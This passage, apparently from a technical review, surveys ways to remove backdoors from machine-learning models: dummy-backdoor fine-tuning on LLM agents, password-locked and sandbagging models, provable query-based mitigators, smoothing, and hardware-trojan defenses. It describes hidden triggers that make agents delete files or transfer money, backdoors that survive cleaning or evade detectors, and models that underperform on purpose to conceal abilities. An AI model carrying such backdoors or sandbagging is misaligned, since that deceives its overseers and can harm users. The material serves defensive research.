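| Deleting the smallest half of the fine-tuned weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fine-tuning on refusals is the method closest to ordinary safety training, since its examples contain harmful requests but no trigger. As a side effect, it removed most of one backdoor but almost none of another. BEEAR worked well against the random-string trigger but cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left helpfulness about the same or slightly higher on two models and lowered it from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 on Mistral.

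The main condition is that the defender knows what the backdoor does, though not necessarily what triggers it. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest using several dummies when the behavior is unknown, which takes more computation and may reduce the model's quality.

Huang and colleagues dropped that condition. They worked with agents, which are language models that act through software tools, and used AgentDyn, a benchmark that checks whether an agent completed a task or carried out an attacker's instruction. The attacker's trigger might be the user's city, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style, and the hidden action might be deleting files or transferring money. The defender's backdoor could not reuse the attacker's trigger or action.

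In about 56% of 115 experiments, the defender erased the first backdoor just by planting a second. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. After the defender trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

Iwahana and colleagues got different results. In their experiments, planting the dummy did little by itself, and the unknown triggers still worked 62% to 94% of the time until the second step. This may be because they used the dummy to teach the model the same behavior as the attacker's backdoor, while Huang and colleagues taught it a different action that could replace the attacker's. The models and training methods also differed, so neither study can test this explanation.

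A more serious uncertainty is how much these defenses depend on the attacker's backdoor resembling the defender's. In all three studies, the same team made both. Huang and colleagues trained every backdoor to print a phrase announcing the trigger before acting, which may have given the backdoors shared mechanisms that a real attacker's would lack. Iwahana and colleagues measured the similarity directly and found that, in the middle and later layers, different kinds of trigger changed the model's internal activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. They caution that some of this similarity may arise because the outputs were similar.

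Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about their defense, and they name a backdoor with dissimilar internal effects as the obvious concern. Huang and colleagues tested one simple countermeasure, planting up to four backdoors together. This reduced the share erased in the first step from about 56% to 36%, though unlearning the defender's backdoor still brought the attack rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also cite 2026 work by other researchers on backdoors designed to survive several stages of fine-tuning. The success rates above therefore apply to attackers who made no special effort to help their backdoors survive.

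### Changing the weights by other means

Some methods rely less on further training of the suspect model. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a set of trusted data, less than 10% of the original training samples, and merges its weights with the suspect model's to dilute the backdoor. The persistence theorem doesn't apply to merging, which can change every weight at once.

*Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, which compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn how a backdoor typically changes the weights. It then finds the layers of the suspect model that show this pattern and suppresses the matching components. On two language models, it balanced removing backdoors with preserving quality better than six other methods did. The tests, unlike those in the dummy-backdoor study, included attackers who adapted to the defense, but such tests can cover only the adaptations that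 the testers thought of. The method also left clean models about as accurate as before, which a defender who has to clean every model would need.

ProtoPurify still depends on the suspect model's backdoor resembling those in the defender's collection. Its effect on an undetectable backdoor hidden in a layer's random numbers is unclear.

### Hidden abilities that a little training restored

In other experiments, hidden behavior was very easy to change without the trigger. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

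For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, also worked in many cases, but it failed when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

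In an experiment with very small models, some were locked from the start of training and others afterward. Both kinds could be unlocked, but those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data.

This result is compatible with *Sleeper Agents* because the unwanted behavior appears without the trigger in one experiment and with it in the other. A password-locked model misbehaves on ordinary inputs, which the defender has, so training on correct demonstrations directly corrects the failures. Training can't target a backdoor in the same way, because the defender lacks the inputs that activate it. Password-locked models therefore show that a conditional rule can be fragile under training, but not that training on ordinary inputs will remove a backdoor.

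The same pattern appears in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a contest organized by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Sandbagging* means concealing one's true abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password, and another team tried to identify those two. A single correct demonstration of a task restored both models to full performance on that task.

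Training on something else was less reliable. One of the two models underperformed on many tasks, and a demonstration of almost any of them improved its performance on the others. The second underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Demonstrations of other tasks barely raised its hacking score, while one solved hacking challenge raised it by 35 percentage points. Training both models to stop refusing requests recovered no hidden ability and lowered most scores.

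Taylor and colleagues conclude that hidden underperformance may be easier to remove than to detect. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because a demonstration sometimes improved honest models as well. One honest model that the team already suspected gained 10 points on a science test, and the team continued to believe it was sandbagging on that test. Such a gain can mislead someone trying to identify sandbaggers, but it is harmless if the only goal is full performance. The researchers recommend that developers use this kind of training whether or not they have detected sandbagging. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons.

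### What a low attack rate leaves open

Most of these studies measure removal by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* sets a stricter standard. A cleaned model should answer a triggered prompt roughly as the original model would have answered it without the trigger, and should answer ordinary prompts as it did before.

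A model can have a low attack rate and still fail this standard. When Huang and colleagues trained models to acknowledge the defender's trigger and decline the harmful action, the action almost disappeared, but the models still announced the trigger every time. In other, more worrying cases, the attacker's trigger came to set off a different action. Someone who tested only for the original action would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, even though the trigger could still make the agent do something harmful.

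Huang and colleagues also examined a cleaned model with a tool that estimates which words its internal activity favors at each layer. The model behaved normally on the attacker's original trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some layers. This is weak evidence that the model still recognized the trigger, because similar words appeared in the backdoored version even for a harmless network address, and the researchers had calibrated the tool on data that included backdoor examples.

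A small test can also miss triggered behavior that remains after training. Iwahana and colleagues measured each attack rate with 99 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrases. Even if none of the 99 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That rate may be too high for an agent that can transfer money, even if it would be acceptable where the behavior is only a nuisance.

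Password-locked models show that a model can do badly on a test and still have the ability being tested. Without the password, they performed like weak models on the tested tasks, yet one demonstration could bring back most of the ability. A backdoor that no longer works after fine-tuning might be similarly easy to restore. Researchers could test this by comparing how many triggered examples it takes to bring the behavior back with how many it takes to teach it to a model that never had it.

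All these measurements also require the trigger, which the researchers had because they planted the backdoor themselves. Without the trigger, the bank can't measure its model's attack rate before or after cleaning. It can only use a method's results on researchers' backdoors to infer how well the method would work against one that Snoogle designed to survive cleaning.

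## Removing a backdoor without looking for it

The bank would not need to measure the attack rate if it had a proof that a cleaning method works against every backdoor, including those that Snoogle designed to survive cleaning. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (STOC 2025) prove results of this kind for a few families of tasks. Their defender queries the suspect model on random inputs and combines the answers, without reading or editing the model's weights.

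### Replacing one query with several random ones

A *parity function* takes a string of n bits and returns 1 if a fixed subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true labels follow a parity function f whose subset the defender doesn't know. The defender has a suspect model f̃ that agrees with f on 99% of all strings. The attacker chose the remaining 1%, which includes x*, the input whose label the defender needs.

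Let + stand for adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Every parity function satisfies

f(x* + u) + f(u) = f(x*)

for any string u, because the contribution of u appears twice and cancels. For example, let f be the parity of the first and third bits, with x* = 1011 and u = 0110. Then x* + u = 1101, both f(1101) and f(0110) equal 1, and their sum is 0, which is also f(1011).

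The defender therefore draws u at random and computes f̃(x* + u) + f̃(u) instead of f̃(x*). Since u is equally likely to be any string, so is x* + u, whatever x* is. Each query has a 1% chance of returning a wrong answer, so the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over three independent choices of u is wrong at most about 0.12% of the time, and a vote over five at most about 0.008%.

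Knowing both x* and the method doesn't help an attacker, who has to choose the wrong answers before the defender draws u. But this assumes that the model is a fixed function. If Snoogle ran the model on its own server, it could add the two queries together, recover x* and change the model's answers. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty for a weak device that uses such equations to hide its input from more powerful ones. The device has to send the two queries to two machines that don't communicate. A bank that relies on this defense should therefore run its own copy of the model.

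A *random self-reduction* computes the answer for one input from the answers on other inputs that each look random. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the idea in the 1980s to study encryption, and other researchers soon used it to correct faulty programs. Chip designers have tried something similar by scrambling the inputs to circuits they don't trust.

Correcting a faulty program can be easier than defending against an attacker. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a program that adds numbers modulo n and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can have the program compute (x + u) + (y − u) for random u and take a majority vote over several runs. This assumes that the errors are random. Each run ends by adding two numbers that total x + y, and only 1/n of all input pairs have that total. Errors concentrated on those pairs would defeat the vote while hardly affecting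 overall accuracy. The parity method avoids this weakness because each of its queries is uniform over the whole domain.

### What counts as a clean model

For parity, the vote recovers the true function. Most tasks have no such exact answer to recover, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success by canonicalization. Their *mitigator* is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw correctly sampled, labeled examples from the population D. It is secure for a family of populations if, for every D in the family, there is a fixed distribution of clean models such that two conditions hold for every suspect model with error at most ε₀:

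- The distribution of the mitigator's output differs from the clean distribution by a negligible amount.
- The output has error at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

"Negligible" is relative to a security parameter s, which the defender can raise, though this takes more work. The clean distribution could be, for instance, the distribution of models an honest training algorithm would produce.

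The strictest version measures the difference by *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the distance is negligible, the probability that the model passes a particular person's tax filing, for example, is almost the same whatever the attacker did. The clean model may still pass a fraudulent filing by mistake, but the attacker had almost no influence over which one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, which guarantees that the result of a computation hardly depends on whether any one person contributed data.

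The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate and the true labels to belong to the family for which the mitigator works, for example by lying close to a linear function. The defender can check the model's accuracy on random labeled examples, but usually has to assume the condition on the labels. This is the only security assumption in the definition, and it concerns how the true labels are generated, which the attacker doesn't control.

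The definition doesn't restrict how the attacker built the model. The attacker could have inserted a signature checker, tampered with the random numbers used in training, or obfuscated the network, and the proof would be the same because it treats the model only as a function with a certain error rate. The undetectability theorems limit what a defender can learn about the model, but the mitigator relies on knowledge about the task instead.

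If the assumption about the labels is false, the guarantee doesn't hold. In some cases a defender may be able to test the assumption. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest that for some global mitigators, high accuracy in the cleaned model might prove that the labels had the required structure, but they don't establish this.

### Rebuilding a whole model from its largest terms

The global mitigator extends the parity example. Any function on n-bit strings is a weighted sum of parity functions. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the sum is

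f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x)

where S ranges over all subsets of the n positions, χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, and the weight f̂(S) is a *Fourier coefficient*. A function is *τ-heavy* if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. A single parity function has one coefficient of size 1. A decision tree with few levels is also heavy, as is a *junta*, a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.

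Suppose the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function h and every input string is equally likely. The mitigator works in two steps:

1. It runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method from cryptography, which queries the suspect model and lists the subsets with large coefficients.
2. It discards the suspect model's coefficients and estimates new ones for the listed subsets from fresh, trustworthy examples.

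The proof shows that the list is the same whatever the attacker did. If the suspect model and h each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², then no coefficient can differ between them by more than τ/3. In the suspect model, the coefficients that are nonzero in h therefore have magnitude at least 2τ/3, and those that are zero in h have magnitude at most τ/3. The algorithm's threshold lies between these values, so except with negligible probability the algorithm lists exactly the nonzero terms of h. The suspect model affects the result only through this list, which the attacker can't change without making the model too inaccurate to qualify.

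The suspect model still saves the defender a lot of work, because the defender can choose which inputs to query. Cryptographers widely believe that learning a parity function from random examples is infeasible if some of the labels are wrong, but it is easy with queries to the function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a similar example with juntas that depend on log n inputs and decision trees of depth log n. The mitigator cleans either kind of model in polynomial time, while the standard learning algorithm takes time on the order of n^(log n). For 128 inputs, that is on the order of 128⁷, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, steps.

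The guarantee requires the suspect model to be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no labels, its error rate can be at most (τ/12)². Since τ can't exceed 1 for such functions, the limit is never above 1 in 144, which the tax authority's 90% accurate detector would not meet. For a decision tree of depth seven on 128 inputs, τ can be as small as 1/64, which lowers the limit to about one error in 590,000. Confirming such a low rate would take hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, so in this case the method saves computing time but not labels.

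Better constants might relax the limit somewhat, but the method can't tolerate a squared error as large as τ², because an attacker could then leave out one of two equally important terms and still meet the accuracy requirement. The missing term would not appear on the list, so the attacker would have influenced the cleaned model.

### Cleaning one answer at a time

The local mitigators apply to tasks whose inputs and outputs are real numbers, such as predicting a price from n measurements. If the true function is linear, it satisfies an equation much like the one for parity, so the defender might try to compute f̃(u) + f̃(x* − u) for a random u.

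This fails because real inputs normally come from a bounded region. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and x* = 0.1. Then x* − u is negative for 90% of the choices of u, and the model's accuracy on valid inputs implies nothing about its answers on negative inputs. Even when x* − u is valid, its distribution depends on x*, so an attacker who knows x* can predict where the query is likely to fall. Bit strings avoid both problems because adding a uniformly random string to any fixed string gives a uniformly random string.

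Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues repair the method with *correlated sampling*. The defender draws a point x uniformly from the region, which must be convex, and follows the straight line from x* through x to the boundary. The defender then picks a second point x′ on this line. Both points are uniformly distributed over the region when considered separately, so an accurate model is probably right on each. Together they lie on a line with x*, and two points on a line determine a linear function everywhere along it. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, the estimate is

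[r′ · f̃(x) − r · f̃(x′)] / (r′ − r).

The probability of choosing a point x′ within distance r of x* should be (r/t)ⁿ, where t is the length of the line. In a ball centered on x*, a uniform choice along the radius would put half of the queries within half the radius, although that inner region fills only 2⁻ⁿ of the volume, or about 0.1% in ten dimensions. An attacker could then corrupt the inner region with almost no loss of accuracy.

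In many dimensions, the two points are usually far from x* and close to each other, which magnifies errors. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, again centered on x*, half of all random points are between 0.986 and 0.997 from the center. If x and x′ lie at those two distances, errors of 0.01 in opposite directions shift the estimate by about 1.8. The error grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, n.

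The mitigator therefore discards pairs that lie too close together, repeats the process many times and takes the median. To answer within δ of the canonical function on every input, it needs a model that is within δ/20n of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs. It uses about 640 × s queries, regardless of the number of dimensions, and no fresh labeled examples. With s = 20, each answer takes 12,800 queries, and the chance of missing the δ target is less than one in 100 million.

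Removing the backdoor takes no labeled examples, but the defender still needs some to check the suspect model's accuracy. If 300 random tests turn up no failures, the defender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Fitting a new linear model would take on the order of n labeled examples, so removal needs few or no fewer labels than refitting when a task has a few hundred measurements or less, but could need far fewer when it has a million.

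An attacker keeps some influence over the cleaned answer, which can fall anywhere within δ of the canonical one. That may be harmless for a price estimate, but not if the bank approves every loan with a score above a cutoff. The defender can limit this influence by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding it down to a multiple of βδ. The attacker can then change the probability of any outcome by at most about 1/β, but the answer's error can grow by up to βδ. For example, β = 20 limits the change in probability to about 5 percentage points.

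A second linear mitigator removes any systematic bias. It uses fresh labeled examples to estimate and subtract the average distortion the attacker introduced, assuming that the noise in the true labels is symmetric and independent of the inputs. The expected answer then equals the true function's value, although the attacker can still make individual answers more variable. The theorem also guarantees slower error growth, but its bound falls below δ only with more than about 5,500 labeled examples. With that many, a defender could often fit a new linear model instead.

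For polynomials of degree d, the defender samples d + 1 points on a line through x* and fits a one-variable polynomial to the answers. The table compares the four mitigators, all of which assume uniformly distributed inputs.

| True labels are close to | Output | Fresh labeled examples | Queries | Accuracy the suspect model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a τ-heavy function of n bits | whole model | number independent of n | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | mean squared error at most (τ/6)² |
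| a linear function | one answer within δ | none | about 640s | within δ/20n on 99% of inputs |
| a linear function plus symmetric noise | one unbiased answer | s | 2s | within δ/n on 90% of inputs |
| a polynomial of degree d | one answer within δ | none | s(d + 1) | within δ/[4(80nd²)ᵈ] on all but 1/(20d) of inputs |

For a polynomial of degree 2 with 100 measurements, the suspect model's typical error must be about four billion times smaller than the error the defender will accept. Learning a polynomial from scratch gets rapidly harder as the degree rises, so a mitigator could save a lot of work, but only if someone can supply a model this accurate.

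Much of this loss is unavoidable for a method that recovers the true function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show this with two polynomials on a ball of radius 1. One is zero everywhere, and the other is (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the center and d is even. They differ by 1 at the center, but when the ball has many dimensions, nearly all of its volume lies close to its surface, where both are almost zero. A model that always returns zero is therefore accurate on nearly all of the ball, whichever polynomial is the true function, and querying it can't reveal whether the correct value at the center is 0 or 1.

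### Where mitigation cannot beat retraining

All four mitigators need to know how the inputs are distributed, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain why some restriction of this kind is necessary. If the supplier is honest and its model labels every input correctly, a mitigator for that model is a learning algorithm that can query the true function. Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries make learning essentially no easier if the algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs.

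The proof turns an algorithm that uses queries into one that doesn't. The learner draws a large enough random sample of labeled examples and runs the original algorithm as if the sample were the entire population. Since the sample includes every label the algorithm could query, the learner can answer all the queries itself. The result also works well on the real population, because a large sample represents it closely. A mitigator that worked for every distribution could therefore be used to learn from scratch with about the same resources, so it would offer no advantage over retraining.

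This argument doesn't apply to a mitigator that works only for uniformly distributed inputs. A finite sample covers a tiny part of the domain, so it is very far from uniform and the mitigator's guarantee would not hold on it.

Knowing the distribution is not enough if the labels have no structure. Suppose every n-bit string is equally likely and has a label determined by a separate coin toss. The labels of other strings then reveal nothing about the label of x*, so a local mitigator could not recover it by taking a vote among them. For global mitigation, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a learner with on the order of k + q random examples can match any mitigator that uses k examples and q queries, provided k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs.

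That bound counts queries and labeled examples equally. In practice, a query may cost a fraction of a cent, while a trustworthy label may require a human auditor, so the bound doesn't rule out saving money. Both results also concern defenders who can only query the model, and the argument based on Feldman's theorem doesn't cover those who can read its weights.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

The averaging defense in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues applies to a wider range of inputs. It runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. Other researchers had used this technique, *randomized smoothing*, against ordinary adversarial examples.

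The theorem covers models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If σ is the size of the noise in each coordinate, the smoothed model's outputs on two inputs x and y differ by at most about 3.84 · |x − y|/σ. This bound holds for any such model, including one designed by an attacker. So if the backdoor moves an input by much less than σ, the smoothed model's output stays almost the same.

More noise protects against larger changes but can make the model less accurate. For uniformly distributed inputs with d coordinates, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where L limits how quickly the true labels change between inputs. The defender can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly, so this assumption about the labels matters less than it does for the mitigators above.

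Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest a way to choose σ for a task whose labels change slowly. For 10,000 coordinates and an initial average error of 0.1, it gives σ = 1, and the average error rises to at most 0.3. Two inputs at most 0.065 apart then get answers within 0.25 of each other. Changing one bit from 0 to 1 moves an input by 1, which raises the bound on the difference between answers to 3.84. That bound is useless because answers can't differ by more than 2. The guarantee becomes meaningful for bit changes only with many more coordinates, although smoothing may work better in practice than the proof guarantees.

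More fundamentally, the defender needs to know roughly how far the backdoor moves an input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise level σ can choose a larger change, and that an error-correcting code can make a signature trigger resistant to noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

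Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts an entire neighborhood around the target. In a large domain, that neighborhood can be such a small fraction of all inputs that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. The tax authority's secret list could work this way, and averaging over slightly altered versions of a filing would then give the same wrong answer. The self-reduction methods avoid this problem because they spread their queries over the whole domain, where an accurate model can't be wrong very often.

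### Which tasks have the required structure?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask whether mitigation is also possible for broader families of tasks that are common in real data. The tax and loan examples that motivate the work fall outside the families covered by the results. Incomes, addresses and loan amounts are far from uniformly distributed, and fraud or default is not known to follow a low-degree polynomial. Even the true labels contain more noise than the theorems allow. To get answers within 0.1 from 100 measurements, the basic linear mitigator needs 99% of the true labels to lie within 0.00005 of a linear function.

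A bank whose task was nearly linear could probably fit its own model, so it would have little reason to hire Snoogle. Small juntas are a better argument for mitigation than nearly linear tasks, because researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from random examples. But a supplier would need some other way to obtain an almost perfect model, such as inside knowledge of which inputs matter.

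Language models are even further from meeting the theorems' conditions, because a prompt can have many acceptable answers and no known equation relates the right answer for one prompt to the right answers for random others. The theorems also don't cover the embedding networks in which Bogdanov and colleagues hide their nearly undetectable backdoor, because an input to these networks has no single true label for a mitigator to approximate.

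Searching for self-reductions automatically could extend the approach. Erata, Goldwasser and colleagues built Bitween, a system that queries a program on related random inputs and fits equations to the answers. On a benchmark of 80 mathematical functions, it found self-reductions for 43 with a fixed set of query patterns, and for 64 when a language model could propose new patterns. These self-reductions include the first known one for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function common in neural networks. This self-reduction computes σ(x) from σ(x + r) and σ(r) for a random r.

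These successes show that more standard formulas have this structure than the few experts had worked out by hand. They don't yet provide a defense for learned tasks, because the benchmark's functions have exact formulas, and a defender who knows the formula doesn't need the suspect model. The sigmoid equation also uses x + r, so on a bounded range of numbers it has the same problem as the parity trick. Erata and colleagues cite a 1989 result that avoids this problem for polynomials over finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around as it does on a clock. If the field is large enough, a polynomial of degree d has an exact self-reduction with d + 1 queries, which doesn't magnify errors as the real-valued version does.

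*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a reason to pursue local methods even if they need more computation per answer. It studies tasks in which an input can have many valid answers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, it constructs such a task where a defender who does extra computation after the input arrives can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The comparison limits the size of the fixed model, since otherwise the defender could build the extra computation into it. The defender trains the model honestly and faces adversarial inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a model bought from Snoogle. It does show that, for some tasks, cleaning one answer at a time could be more secure than producing a whole clean model, as well as requiring less computation.

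Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also suggest using the suspect model's architecture or weights, which their mitigators ignore. These might reveal self-reductions that queries alone would not. A defender who downloads a model already has its weights, but nobody has yet shown how to use them to build a mitigator with a comparable proof.

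## What hardware trojans teach about disabling unknown triggers

A random self-reduction scrambles a model's inputs, and a similar technique protects computer chips against *hardware trojans*, which are malicious circuit changes that lie dormant until a trigger arrives. Engineers have built several defenses against trojans and measured their overhead, and other researchers have bypassed some of them.

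### The chip buyer's problem

Most chip companies, and even some governments, can't afford to build a leading-edge chip factory, or foundry, so they send their finished designs to someone else's. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that such a foundry would cost $15–20 billion by 2020.

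A buyer who distrusts foreign foundries can use an older one at home, but its chips will be far less efficient. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) give the example of India, whose domestic technology was then 25 years behind and about 100 million times worse than the best available, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

The foundry is only one possible attacker. A single rogue employee could also alter the design. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* distinguishes seven scenarios. The attacker may belong to the design team, supply a licensed component, tamper with the design software, target a reconfigurable chip, or intervene during fabrication, testing or distribution.

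Engineers describe a trojan by its trigger and its *payload*, the harm it does once triggered, such as leaking an encryption key or shutting down the chip. Digital triggers arise from the chip's ordinary operation. They include *time bombs*, which go off after a certain number of clock cycles or uses, and *cheat codes*, which are particular values or sequences of values. Other triggers are physical, such as a change in temperature or voltage.

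Even when someone finds hidden circuitry, its purpose may be unclear. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) describes how Skorobogatov and Woods found an undocumented way to extract configuration data from a military-grade chip. The manufacturer replied that it was there for failure analysis.

A buyer could in principle prove that a circuit does only what its specification allows. But Zhang and colleagues explain that a full proof for a large circuit takes too much computation, and that the buyer may not have a trustworthy specification to check the circuit against.

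Random testing is as unlikely to find a rare cheat code as it was to find the bank's backdoor. Tests run in simulation can also miss time bombs, because simulators are much slower than chips. A bomb with a 40-bit counter goes off after about 1.1 trillion cycles, which takes 18 minutes on a chip running at a billion cycles per second but about 35 years in a design simulator running at a thousand.

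### Detectors and the trojans that passed them

Because a trojan has to stay inactive during testing, several teams built tools that look for inactive parts of a circuit. Matthew Hicks and colleagues proposed *unused circuit identification* (UCI), which compares pairs of connected signals during the design's tests. If two signals always carry the same value, a plain wire could replace the circuitry between them without changing any test result, so UCI flags that circuitry as suspicious.

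*Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) presents a trojan that UCI did not flag. Placed in an open-source processor, it let an ordinary program take control of the machine. The paper concludes that any similar method will have difficulty if it defines correct behavior only by a set of tests, because no practical set of tests is complete.

FANCI, short for "functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification", estimates how often flipping each input to a piece of logic would change the output, across all possible combinations of the other inputs. It doesn't depend on tests. If an input affects the output only when 65 others have the right values, the fraction is 2⁻⁶⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. Inputs to ordinary logic usually affect the output far more often.

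In a 2013 contest, research groups from several continents hid trojans in designs of their own choosing. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues report in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* that FANCI detected every stealthy trojan but only a few of those that activated often. They recommend combining FANCI with ordinary testing, which should expose trojans that activate often.

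Later in 2014, Zhang and colleagues presented trojans that evaded both FANCI and another detector, VeriTrust, and also passed functional testing. They suggested extensions to both detectors but found no easy fix. The extensions generally need a lot of computation, and a stricter threshold in FANCI flags more harmless wires, which an engineer then has to examine.

These detectors still make an attacker's job harder. But each looks for a characteristic of known trojans, without proof that every trojan has it. The detectors that missed backdoors in the 2026 image-classifier experiments have the same weakness.

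### Disabling triggers without finding them

In *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011), Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan describe a method that leaves any malicious logic in place but changes what reaches it. They treat a chip as a collection of units, such as memory controllers and multipliers, any of which may contain a trojan. They use a different countermeasure for each kind of digital trigger.

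A time bomb needs a record of how much time has passed, and cutting the power erases that record if the unit has no memory that survives a reset. Suppose testers run a unit for 10 million cycles after switching it on and see only correct behavior. If the finished chip resets the unit at least once every 10 million cycles, a counter inside it can never get past the range that the testers covered. At a billion cycles per second, this takes 100 resets per second, and each reset also erases some useful working data.

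**Single-value codes and encryption.** The chip disables a single-value cheat code by encrypting the unit's inputs. A memory unit only has to store a value, so the chip can add a random string to it bit by bit before storage, then add the same string again to recover it. If the trigger is one 64-bit value, a freshly scrambled value matches it with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. At a billion values per second, a match would occur about once in 585 years.

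When a unit computes on encoded inputs, the chip must be able to recover the correct result from the unit's output. For example, to multiply 6 by 7 without sending 6 to the multiplier, the chip can send 30 and 7, then divide the result by 5. This is a simple random self-reduction if the chip chooses the factor of 5 at random.

Many computations have no such convenient encoding. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) describes input scrambling as originally limited to specialized cryptographic functions. This seriously restricts its use in units that compute, though not in units that only store or move data. Where encoding fails, a designer can duplicate the unit and compare the two outputs. Duplication takes more chip area and helps only if the same trigger doesn't corrupt both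 copies in the same way.

Some cheat codes are patterns of events, such as reads and writes, none of which is unusual by itself. Encrypting the values doesn't hide the pattern, so the chip changes the order of events or inserts dummy ones. If it sends ten different requests in random order, the chance of any particular order is 1 in 3,628,800. When the order matters to the computation, the chip can only insert dummy events.

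On SPEC 2006, a standard set of benchmark programs, these measures slowed the processor by less than 1% on average. Waksman and Sethumadhavan also classified 19 digital attacks from a hardware design competition by type of trigger. The entrants had designed those attacks before this defense was published, so the attacks can be used to test whether the categories match what people build, but not how well the defense would hold up against an attacker who knew about it.

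### What scrambling adds to testing

An attacker who knows about the scrambling could use a less specific trigger, one that fires on many scrambled inputs. Waksman and Sethumadhavan answer that such a trigger would probably have fired during testing. If a fraction p of scrambled inputs sets off the trojan, the chance that T random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ᵀ. For a trigger that fires on one input in 100,000, the chance that a million tests all miss it is about 1 in 22,000.

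This argument depends on scrambling. Without it, an attacker can wait until testing is over and then send the trigger. Scrambling makes the inputs that reach the unit in use look like the random inputs it received in testing, so the attacker can no longer choose an input that the testers were unlikely to try.

The argument doesn't rule out every trojan. A trojan that responds to one scrambled input in a million has about a 37% chance of passing a million tests, and once in use, a busy chip might trigger it many times a second. The attacker can't choose when this happens, so the trojan is of little use for altering one particular payment. But if the payload destroys the chip, the attacker may not care about the timing.

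The defense also requires honest validation, because a tester who works for the attacker can ignore a failure. The circuits that scramble inputs, generate random numbers and control resets must also be free of trojans, but they are small enough that verifying them thoroughly is more realistic than verifying the whole chip. The defense covers only digital triggers, so physical triggers and payloads that are always active need other countermeasures.

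*Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) combines three layers of defense because an attacker may find a way around any single one. FANCI first examines the design, scrambling is the second layer, and monitors in the finished chip check for payloads that have activated despite the other two.

The thesis also considers a malicious designer who adds circuitry to break the scrambler's random-number generator. In a case study on an encryption circuit, a designer who accepted a 10% chance of success would have had to increase the area threefold without the defender noticing. Scrambling can therefore force the attacker to build something much easier to notice, though it doesn't make the attack impossible.

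### Circuits with provable resilience

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) built on input scrambling to obtain a numerical guarantee for a much wider range of circuits. Its method, *testing amplification*, divides a computation among three untrusted chips using multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique in which each participant handles values that look random on their own. An attacker therefore can't send a cheat code to any one chip, and a chip's inputs don't reveal whether it is being tested.

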